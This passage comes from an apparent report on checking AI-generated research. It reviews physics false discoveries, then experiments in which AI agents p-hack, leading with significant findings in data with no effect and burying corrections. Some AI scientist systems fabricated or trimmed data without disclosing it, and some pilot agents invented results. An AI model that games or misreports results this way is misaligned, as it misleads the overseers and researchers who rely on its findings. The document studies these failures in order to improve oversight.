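Cosmic rays that passed through both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector with its own clock, confirmed the diagnosis. The difference between the times recorded by the two detectors had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and returned to normal after the repair. Records that could expose the fault had therefore existed for three years before the announcement. In the spring of 2012, measurements of neutrinos from CERN by several detectors at Gran Sasso showed no sign that they travelled faster than light.

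Most physicists had doubted the result from the start, and the OPERA team had asked others to scrutinise it. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had reached Earth a few hours before its light, but at the speed OPERA measured they would have arrived about four years before it. This mismatch was a good reason to check all the equipment, including the cables, though it wasn't decisive because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

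### BICEP2 and galactic dust

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, studied the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. In March 2014, its team reported a swirling pattern in the radiation's polarisation. Theorists had predicted that gravitational waves from the universe's first moments could leave such a pattern. The team rejected the hypothesis that there were no such gravitational waves at 7.0σ, or 5.9σ after subtracting its best estimate of dust's contribution.

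The swirls were real, but dust grains in our galaxy can produce them too. Dust grows brighter relative to the background radiation at higher frequencies, so astronomers can distinguish the two by observing at several frequencies. BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. The team had to estimate the dust in its patch of sky from models, because the European satellite Planck had not yet released its measurements of that area.

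In September 2014, the Planck team showed that dust could account for a signal of about that size. In January 2015, ten months after the announcement, the two teams published a joint analysis that found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. Observing for longer at 150 GHz would not have distinguished gravitational waves from dust. The Keck Array, a group of similar telescopes at the same site, detected the same pattern at that frequency because the same dust was in its field of view.

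### Fluctuations and artefacts compared

| Case | Reported strength | Cause | Fluctuation or artefact? | What exposed it, and how long that took | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 GeV excess | 3.9σ local, 2.1σ global (ATLAS) | Chance | Fluctuation | New data, under 8 months | Correcting for the search and waiting for new data |
| OPERA | 6.0σ | Bad cable connection and fast clock | Artefact | Inspection of the timing equipment, 5 months | Comparing clocks with a neighbouring detector |
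| BICEP2 | 7.0σ, or 5.9σ after a dust estimate | Dust in our galaxy | Artefact | Planck's measurements, 10 months | Observing at a second frequency |
| BLC1 | 18 times the noise | Interference from electronics | Artefact that passed a filter by chance | Discarded detections, 2.5 years after the observation | Searching for lookalikes, or a second telescope at the same time |
| Eight signals from 820 stars | 94% to 99.9% confidence | Unknown | Unknown, probably artefacts | Still unexplained; no repeat in 2022 | A second telescope at the same time |
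| Avida classifier | Nearly 100% confidence | Guided search for the network's mistakes | Artefact | The known list of self-copiers, at once | Running the program |

Correcting for the look-elsewhere effect worked for the 750 GeV excess, reducing its significance from 3.9σ to 2.1σ. It could not have helped with OPERA, which had set out to measure one number. OPERA's 6σ result would have weakened to an unremarkable p-value of 0.05 only if the team had made about 50 million similar measurements and reported just the best one. BICEP2's 7σ result would have required about 40 billion. The p-values for OPERA and BICEP2 correctly ruled out chance as the explanation.

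More data can distinguish the two kinds of error only if the new data don't share the artefact. The 750 GeV excess disappeared when the amount of data quadrupled, but the test with short neutrino pulses used the same cable as before, and the Keck Array observed through the same dust. The hospital's equivalent of Planck's measurements would be a trial that assigned the drug at random, so that diabetics were as likely as other patients to receive it.

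BLC1 falls between the two categories. The signal was an artefact caused by interference, but it passed the on/off test by luck, because the search covered so many signals. A correction based on random radio noise would have missed this, since a signal 18 times the noise level is far too strong to be noise. The null data had to contain interference. If the on-source and off-source observing times are equal, one way to get such data is to swap the labels, treating the off-source positions as targets, and count the signals that appear only there. That would measure how often interference passes by luck, much as LIGO's time shifts measured how often unrelated glitches coincided.

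Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, calculate how much a single positive result is worth when something other than the effect can also produce one. They assume that the searcher has no idea what fraction of targets have the effect:

Bayes factor = 1 + (T/2) × (1/C − 1)

The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio for the effect existing at all. T is the probability of detecting the effect where it is present, and C is the probability that something else produces a positive. If T is 0.9 and C is 0.01, one positive multiplies the odds that the effect exists by about 46. If C is 0.1, it multiplies them by only about 5. With C at 0.01, perfect detection would raise that factor from 46 only to about 50.

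A harder problem is that nobody can measure C for causes nobody has thought of. Suppose an astronomer has excluded every known cause and gives a probability q to some undiscovered natural process that would explain the signal as well as aliens would. The signal doesn't favour either explanation, so the odds in favour of aliens cannot exceed (1 − q)/q. To reach odds of 100 to 1, q must be below about 1%.

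The same limit applies to an AI-generated discovery. If an overseer assigns a 5% probability to an unidentified artefact that would produce the same records, the odds for the discovery cannot exceed 19 to 1, however small the p-value. To raise the odds further, the overseer needs a test that the artefact would probably fail, and such a test may work even if nobody can identify the artefact. A second telescope would have exposed BLC1 as interference even if nobody had heard of intermodulation, and a neighbouring detector's clock could have exposed OPERA's error even if nobody had suspected the cable.

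### Why these cases give no error rate

Case histories leave out errors that nobody noticed, so these cases cannot show how common such errors are. They also cannot show how often the same checks would reject a true discovery.

The times in the table are probably too encouraging. OPERA's claim contradicted one of the best-tested theories in physics, and BICEP2's would have been among the most important discoveries in cosmology, so hundreds of experts looked for mistakes. A claim that a common drug halves the risk of an eye disease is important but not astonishing. Most claims agents produce will attract even less attention, and no one may ever try hard to disprove a plausible false one.

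In hindsight, the checks in the last column also look easier to find than they were. OPERA's team had a long chain of cables, clocks and calibrations to examine, and comparing clocks with a neighbouring experiment was one of many possible checks. The successful check alone doesn't show how many others the team would have tried first.

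## Experiments on AI agents that choose their own analysis

Experiments can measure an AI agent's error rate, which case histories can't, because researchers can run the agent hundreds of times on data for which they know the right answer. Several groups did this in 2026. Most were studying p-hacking, in which an analyst tries different outcomes, subgroups or statistical models until one gives a small p-value, then reports that one. Each choice may be defensible, which is why statisticians call the problem the garden of forking paths.

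### Looking for a finding where there is none

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme meant to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. A codebook set the general method, a regression comparing people in the programme with people outside it, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and what to adjust for.

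The agent's task was to provide "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The prompt encouraged exploring the data, but also required the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. It included no instruction to cheat. An agent that picked one comparison in advance would have found a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Agent | Main finding significant (p ≤ 0.05) | Tests it said it had run (median) | Corrected for them somewhere in the report | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
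|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

(The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding.)

Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 plain comparisons. An agent that always reported the best of these would reach significance at most about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 0.6). Luna, Sol and Sonnet exceeded that rate, so they must also have gained from trying subgroups or adjustments.

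Most of the agents corrected for their searching somewhere in the report, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the result, and few reports mentioned the correction near the top. In 85% of Luna's reports of significant results, the opening gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding, compared with about a third for the two Claude models. An overseer who reads only the summary will often miss the agent's own warning.

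The analyses themselves were sound. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs Luna had written for its chosen analyses on new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. Rerunning the analyses on a second dataset would therefore have exposed nearly all of the false findings.

Simulated data might affect an agent's behavior in ways that real data don't, so the team also used data from three published economics experiments. The team either shuffled the record of who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna still reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

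### Replaying the agent

If a human analyst reports a result, nobody can find out what the same person would have reported had the data come out differently. With an agent, the overseer can erase its memory and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves a program that repeats only its chosen analysis. Call the resulting p-value p.
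2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, typically a tenth of the data, and run the saved program on each. They call a subsample favourable if its p-value is no larger than p.
3. They give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each, some favourable and some unfavourable, and record how often the agent chooses the same analysis.
4. They calculate how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when it looks good:

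   ratio = Pr(chosen if favourable) / Pr(chosen overall)

5. They multiply p by this ratio.

If there is no effect, a fraction p of datasets will be favourable by chance. The overall probability in step 4 is therefore a weighted average:

Pr(chosen overall) = p × Pr(chosen if favourable) + (1 − p) × Pr(chosen if unfavourable)

Suppose p = 0.03, and the agent chooses the analysis on 40% of favourable subsamples and 19.4% of unfavourable ones. The overall probability that it chooses the analysis is 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.194, or about 20%. The ratio of 40% to 20% is 2, so the corrected p-value is 2 × 0.03, or 0.06.

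The multiplication applies Bayes' rule. The overseer sees this analysis only when the agent chose it, so the corrected p-value is the probability that the analysis would look at least this good in those cases if there were no effect. That probability is p multiplied by the ratio. If the agent would have reported the same analysis whatever the data showed, the ratio is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. The corrected p-value is 1 if the agent would have reported the analysis only when it looked at least this good.

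A test with known selection rules shows why readers can't tell from the final report which correction it needs. The researchers gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions of support for welfare on immigration and a rule for choosing one. On the full dataset, all three rules below led to the same regression, with p = 0.026. Because the rules were explicit, the researchers could calculate the exact correction.

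| Rule | Estimated ratio | Corrected p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the regression named in advance | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report whichever result is most negative | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.3 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

An overseer comparing the three results would see the same regression and the same number in each. The results deserve different amounts of belief because what the agent would have done with other data differs between them.

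### What the correction achieves and what it needs

The replay test counts a finding as significant only if the upper 95% bound on its corrected p-value is below 0.05. The bound allows for the limited number of replays. These are Luna's results:

| Data | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5.1% |
| Real studies with a shuffled or invented treatment | 97% | 5.9% |
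| Simulated trials, programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The first figure after replay is 5 false findings in 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Even 11% is far below 98%, but part of the improvement comes from 19 datasets in which none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis again. The method could not assess the findings in those datasets, and the test treats them as not significant.

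The correction also misses real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time. Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new dataset of the same size would have given a significant result 68% of the time, compared with 49.5% for replay. An overseer who can get new data should therefore prefer that to replay, which is most useful when nobody can collect the data again.

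It relies on several assumptions:

- **The agent chooses the analysis reasonably often.** Otherwise the replays contain too few matches to estimate the ratio.
- **The agent is about as selective on a subsample as on the full data.** A weak effect that influences its choice in 2,000 people may be invisible in 200.
- **The people or groups in the data are independent of one another.** The method does not cover time series or maps.
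- **Nobody changed the prompt after seeing results.** The researchers can replay the agent but not a user who kept asking for something better.
- **The agent describes its work accurately.** Each replay has to state which model and hypothesis it tested and whether they match the original. The researchers call this assumption "trust your agent", and recommend that a stronger model check the matches if the agent is a weak one.
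- **The p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.** Replay corrects for selection and leaves artefacts alone.

The eye-disease claim would fail several of these. An agent choosing from a million pairs of drugs and illnesses would seldom pick the same pair twice. If the pair's p-value were 1 in 10 million, hardly any subsample a tenth of the size would produce one as low, leaving almost no favourable subsamples to replay. And if the agent did pick the pair consistently, the reason might be that doctors consistently avoid giving the drug to diabetics. Replay suits an agent that has a specific question and a moderate number of ways to answer it.

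The agent accounts for most of Luna's running time. In some experiments, it took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Luna needed between 240 and 640 replays for each finding in these tests, and 1,000 or more for each of the two applications described below. The researchers cut the number of replays by a factor of three to five by first running a small pilot, then assigning more replays to whichever group of subsamples would reduce the uncertainty most. They also had to edit the codebook for each subsample, because agents in early trials noticed that the stated sample size didn't match the file and spent part of the analysis trying to explain the difference.

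### Two published papers

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to data from a 1994 paper by David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise and compared the changes in employment. Gunsilius and colleagues prompted the agent to try several defensible versions of this comparison and lead with the "most statistically compelling finding".

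Luna reported that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis again on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, a ratio of 1.72. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the replay test.

The agents had to decide how to measure employment, for example by counting workers or by converting part-time jobs to full-time equivalents, and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. The logs show that they picked each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Yet two stronger models that reviewed the analyses judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

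Sol's run on the same data shows why the agents' own corrections can't replace the replays. Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples it counted between 6 and 194, and at least a quarter of its replays chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. Correcting for those 26 therefore doesn't guarantee the error rate, even though it made the finding nonsignificant. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

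The other application examined whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, using data on about 155,000 survey respondents in 46 countries. The prompt came from an imaginary researcher who worked with groups favouring more open immigration. Luna tested six kinds of welfare support. All six estimates were negative, the opposite of what the client wanted, and Luna led with unemployment benefits (reported p = 0.012) because that estimate was the clearest. In its log, Luna described the other regressions as a check on breadth and denied that results were driving its choices.

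The replays suggest that an agent can resist its client's politics and still favour significant results. Luna chose the analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, a ratio of 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and its upper bound was below 0.05. The mathematical guarantee is weaker here because it is for subsamples that are a small fraction of the data, and with so few countries, each subsample had to include 16 of the 46.

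### Agents with assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had found that agents did lean towards a political side. Their agents ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received the opposing belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one.

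The agents' conclusions followed their beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same data and stated their own views. The gap between the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the corresponding human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect to find, 40% of the agents' gap remained.

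The two sides began with almost identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds. Agents on both sides found a small negative association early. An anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were responsible and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, but each agent was more willing to question a result it didn't expect. The choice of which model to report then widened the gap.

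Review did little to stop this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority. The reviewers saw a summary of the final analysis, much as a journal's readers would, and did not know about the other 99 models. They also agreed only weakly with one another, so passing was not a very exact standard.

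Miao and colleagues propose using agents to show a reader the analyses that a report leaves out. Their m-value measures how unusual a result is among other defensible analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × (share of analyses at least as extreme in the same direction)

For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review. About 71% gave negative estimates and the rest gave positive ones. If the human teams had picked defensible analyses at random, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%.

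Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the whole collection cost roughly $100. At that price, the 640 replays that Gunsilius and colleagues ran for each finding in the simulated trials with no effect would cost about $1,100. The m-value is therefore a cheap way to discover that a conclusion depends on one unusual choice. It can't show that a conclusion is true, because all the analyses use the same data and may share an artefact. The m-value also depends on which agents are included in the comparison, and adding more agents with extreme views would make extreme results look ordinary.

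The m-value can also fail to detect selection. Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, although the replays showed that Luna favoured the result when it was significant. The m-value is based on what other analysts would have found in the same data, whereas replay tests what the same agent would have reported with other data.

The effect of assigned beliefs did not last. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got almost the same result with Sonnet 4.6, where 59% of agents reported a significant effect in the direction of their assigned belief, but no agents did so with Sonnet 5.5 or Luna. They cite Queen and Zou, who found that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months.

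### Thousands of runs on three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much encouragement it takes to change an agent's conclusion. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent had to decide whether one of three datasets supported a given hypothesis:

- Football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.
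- Programmers take longer to finish tasks when they use AI.
- People who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

Unlike Gunsilius and colleagues, they told the agents exactly what quantity to estimate. The agents still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on television news they even disagreed about the direction of the effect.

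The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, a sceptical one described the hypothesis as probably false, and an enthusiastic one told the agent to assume it was already convinced the hypothesis was true. The other two told the agent to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis. The more extreme of these also told it not to mention the search in its report, and that it must succeed by whatever means. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts was modest.

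An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run. Bertran and colleagues added this step after some agents in pilot runs invented their results and others recalled the published answer about referees without analysing the data.

| Prompt | Share of reports that passed the audit |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | 79% |
| Neutral | 77% |
| Enthusiastic | 78% |
| Told to search for support | 47% |
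| Told to search for support at any cost | 43% |

The audit therefore caught more of the worst behaviour, but more than two in five of the agents explicitly told to p-hack still passed. Excluding the failed reports narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Pass rates also varied by model. Under the most extreme prompt, 68% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reports passed, compared with 16% of Qwen3 Coder's. An agent with a low pass rate may have p-hacked more, or only more clumsily.

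Bertran and colleagues also used repeated runs to check whether details missing from a written analysis affected its result. They gave agents one human team's description of its analysis of the referee data and let them fill in whatever it had left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the undocumented choices had made little difference. An overseer could test the hospital's write-up in the same way and ask about the missing details if the agents got very different answers.

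### Why the results differ

Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief was enough to change an agent's conclusion, while Bertran and colleagues found that it made little difference when the agent wasn't told to search. Miao and colleagues acknowledge the contrast, citing Bertran's study and an earlier one by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), as evidence that explicit prompting can make agents inflate their estimates but that a hint about the desired direction has only a modest effect.

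One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave even a mild preference many chances to affect the result. The two teams also used different models and questions, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The newer models show how much the wording and the task can matter:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
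| Find something "compelling, defensible" in data with no effect | Significant in 74% of reports | Significant in 98% of reports |
| Report the "most statistically compelling" minimum-wage result | No sign of selection (ratio 1.00) | Selection (ratio 1.72) |
| Study immigration with an assigned belief | No significant result in the belief's direction | No significant result in the belief's direction |

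In 97% of its minimum-wage replays, Sonnet openly declined to lead with its statistically strongest result. On the full dataset, it explained that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. But when the prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible" finding, it reported false ones three times out of four.

Perhaps the blunter request was easier to recognise as p-hacking. Sonnet also sometimes recognised the data, naming Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions. Disguising the data roughly halved that share and left the ratio at 1.01, so memory of the paper probably isn't the main explanation. The tasks differed in other ways too, including how many outcomes the agent could choose from.

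*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill with methods from the ability to resist pressure to reach a particular answer. Reviewers who check whether an analysis is sound are mostly testing skill. Newer agents do well on that test, with pass rates of up to 99.5% for their analyses of the minimum-wage data, compared with 86% for Miao and colleagues' older agents on different tasks. Luna wrote many of those sound analyses, but it also found significant effects in 98% of datasets that contained none.

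An overseer therefore can't rely on a model's good behaviour in someone else's experiment. The test has to use the same model and prompt, with data as close as possible to the real records, and someone has to repeat it when the model changes. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt, which anyone else would need to run such a test, along with the code and data.

With this method, a few runs are usually enough to detect an agent that often reports false findings. Suppose the overseer shuffles the records five times and runs the agent on each version. If the agent reported false findings 54% of the time, as Opus did, the chance of seeing none in five runs would be about 2%. Showing that an agent rarely reports false findings takes many more runs, because five clean runs are still compatible with a false-finding rate of up to 45%.

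## Experiments on reviewers of AI-generated research

Overseers who can't rerun an agent have to rely on reviewers, who may be people or other AI systems. Researchers measure how well reviewers do by giving them work with known flaws. Besides noticing flaws, reviewers may have to confirm that a result is right or decide whether a flaw invalidates the claim. A reviewer who is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the others.

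### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures. Both systems take a machine-learning research task and produce a finished paper. For the tests, the researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen before, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

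The first was choosing easy benchmarks (datasets used to compare methods). The researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty, each with a meaningless name and an invented "best previous score", and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist picked from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers withheld the previous scores.

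To test for data leakage, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test answers. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied. This helped it beat the limit, with three scores of 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

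The test for metric misuse used two equally valid measures of accuracy and data containing errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both selected results after the fact. Each system scores its own experiments and builds on the best one. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data, and reversed only the test scores. Test data are meant for measuring a method's performance after it has been chosen, so the reversal should have made no difference. After the reversal, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from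 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these failures when told what to look for. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without, and planted it by hand where it was rare. They gave the reviewer either the paper alone or the paper with the trace logs and code.

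| Failure | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. It passed 53% of the flawed projects and 56% of the sound ones, so a pass was almost no evidence of soundness. The logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, and a sound project was then about 3.2 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. If half of all projects have the failure, a pass raises the probability that a project is free of it from 50% to 76%. That is a substantial improvement and requires only saving some files, but a pass is still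 far weaker evidence than a second hospital's test of the eye-disease claim, which would multiply the odds by 800.

Logs help because a paper can leave out the experiments that didn't work. The hospital agent's write-up describes one test, but its log would list a million. A better model might learn more from the paper, but it couldn't recover experiments that the paper never mentions.

The reviewer knew which failure to look for, an advantage a real reviewer would lack. The researchers also edited the logs to match the leakage they planted, so the experiment doesn't show how a reviewer would perform if an agent's logs were incomplete or false. Overseers should therefore take the logs from the system that runs the agent's code, not from the agent's own account of its work.

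### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

Even when everything needed to see a flaw is on the page, reviewers can still misjudge it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw:

1. A language model extracted the details of one experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper and wrote them up as a proposal.
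2. It planned a single flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to include it. The typical edit changed about 2% of a proposal of some 1,050 words.
3. Automated checks removed pairs if the edit made no real difference to the experiment, if nobody could detect the flaw from the text, or if the wording gave it away.
4. The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved, which left 1,858.

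One common flaw was changing something else along with the method under test, so that nobody could tell which change had caused the result. Other flaws included giving one method extra tuning and using a measure that didn't match the claim.

Each model read both proposals and chose the one it judged sounder, then did so again with the order reversed. It got credit only if it was right both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, the sound proposal usually came first in that order. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

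Models often identified the flaw even when they chose correctly in only one order of the proposals. Another model checked the explanations for the correct choices in these cases and judged that 85.5% identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. The same models preferred the flawed proposal when the order was reversed. Models also tended to mistake detail, openness or common practice for rigour. One model identified an information leak in a proposal but still preferred that proposal because it disclosed the leak.

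On a harder subset of the pairs, two models did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Overseers can't name the type of a flaw that nobody has found yet. Separate critiques of each proposal, with the problems sorted into critical, notable and minor, also helped the models, and any overseer can provide these.

Ebadian and colleagues call their accuracy figures optimistic. A real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses, and it doesn't come with a sound version that differs in only one place. Some design choices can't be judged until someone runs the experiment. When models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the sound proposal in a pair the higher score only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse this way than in individual side-by-side comparisons.

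However, the choice of pairs makes the models look worse. The researchers had removed the easiest pairs, and a check by people with graduate training in machine learning suggested that about 14% of the remaining pairs contained no clear flaw, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%. The check doesn't show how well people would do unaided, because the checkers knew that one proposal in each pair had been altered and could see the differences highlighted.

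### Errors in whole papers

A reviewer of a full paper has to find an error before judging it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a person would have had to check about 16 reports to find one confirmed error. The researchers counted the rest as false alarms. Some may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but the researchers' case studies suggested this was rare.

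The models' performance depended heavily on the type of error. Within four attempts, o3 found 63% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated images.

Newer systems do much better on the mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used only the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in one pass. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model to review each part of a paper in depth and then combines the reports, found 89.7%. The researchers compare these figures with the 21.1% from 2025. That earlier score covered all types of error and used a stricter matching rule, so some of the apparent progress comes from an easier test.

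Every paper in this test contained an error, so the test doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms. A trial in which Google offered an earlier version to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences gives some idea. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. At the more theoretical conference, 12% said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, compared with 35% at the other. Authors who answered may have liked the tool more than those who didn't answer.

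Detection rates in other fields have been lower. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from leading science and medical journals. Four current models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. When they reviewed the unaltered articles, 75.6% of their reviews recommended major revision or rejection, and one model recommended one or the other every time. Some of those objections were probably fair, since published articles have real weaknesses. But a reviewer that objects to every article doesn't help an overseer choose between claims.

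The instructions given to a reviewing model also affect how many errors it finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions and had two older models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included one more sentence instructing them to verify the work. Including the papers' figures made the models find fewer errors and give higher scores.

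### Filtering claims for scarce experts

An AI reviewer doesn't have to be reliable enough to accept claims if its job is only to discard bad ones before an expert reads them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat the two possible mistakes differently. Discarding a valid claim may lose a discovery, while keeping an invalid one only costs an expert's time. They define two rates, in which "negative" means that the filter rejected the claim:

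false negative rate (FNR) = Pr(rejected | valid)

true negative rate (TNR) = Pr(rejected | invalid)

The aim is to maximize the true negative rate while keeping the false negative rate below a limit, such as 5%. Overall accuracy would be a poor target because, when few claims are valid, a filter can score well by rejecting everything.

Their method, OSVERIFY, relies on the idea that it is easier to check a suspected error than to find one:

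1. A model divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts, and lists possible errors in the whole and in each part.
2. A second model, the validator, examines each suspected error several times and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial.
3. The filter rejects the solution if the validator calls any one error substantial often enough.

This resembles debate between models, but the validator also has to decide whether an error matters.

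The researchers tested the method on three sets of mathematical solutions that experts or official answers had already settled. They compared it with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter rejects it if enough of the judgments are negative. With the FNR limited to 5%, the results were:

| Problem set | Invalid solutions rejected by voting | Rejected by OSVERIFY | Reduction in invalid solutions left for experts |
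|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 52% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 50% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 34% |

The average reduction was 46%, and extra training for the validator raised it to 57%. Both figures are for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose a relatively weak model to simulate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve.

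A filter lowers the number of claims an expert must read to find one valid claim to:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

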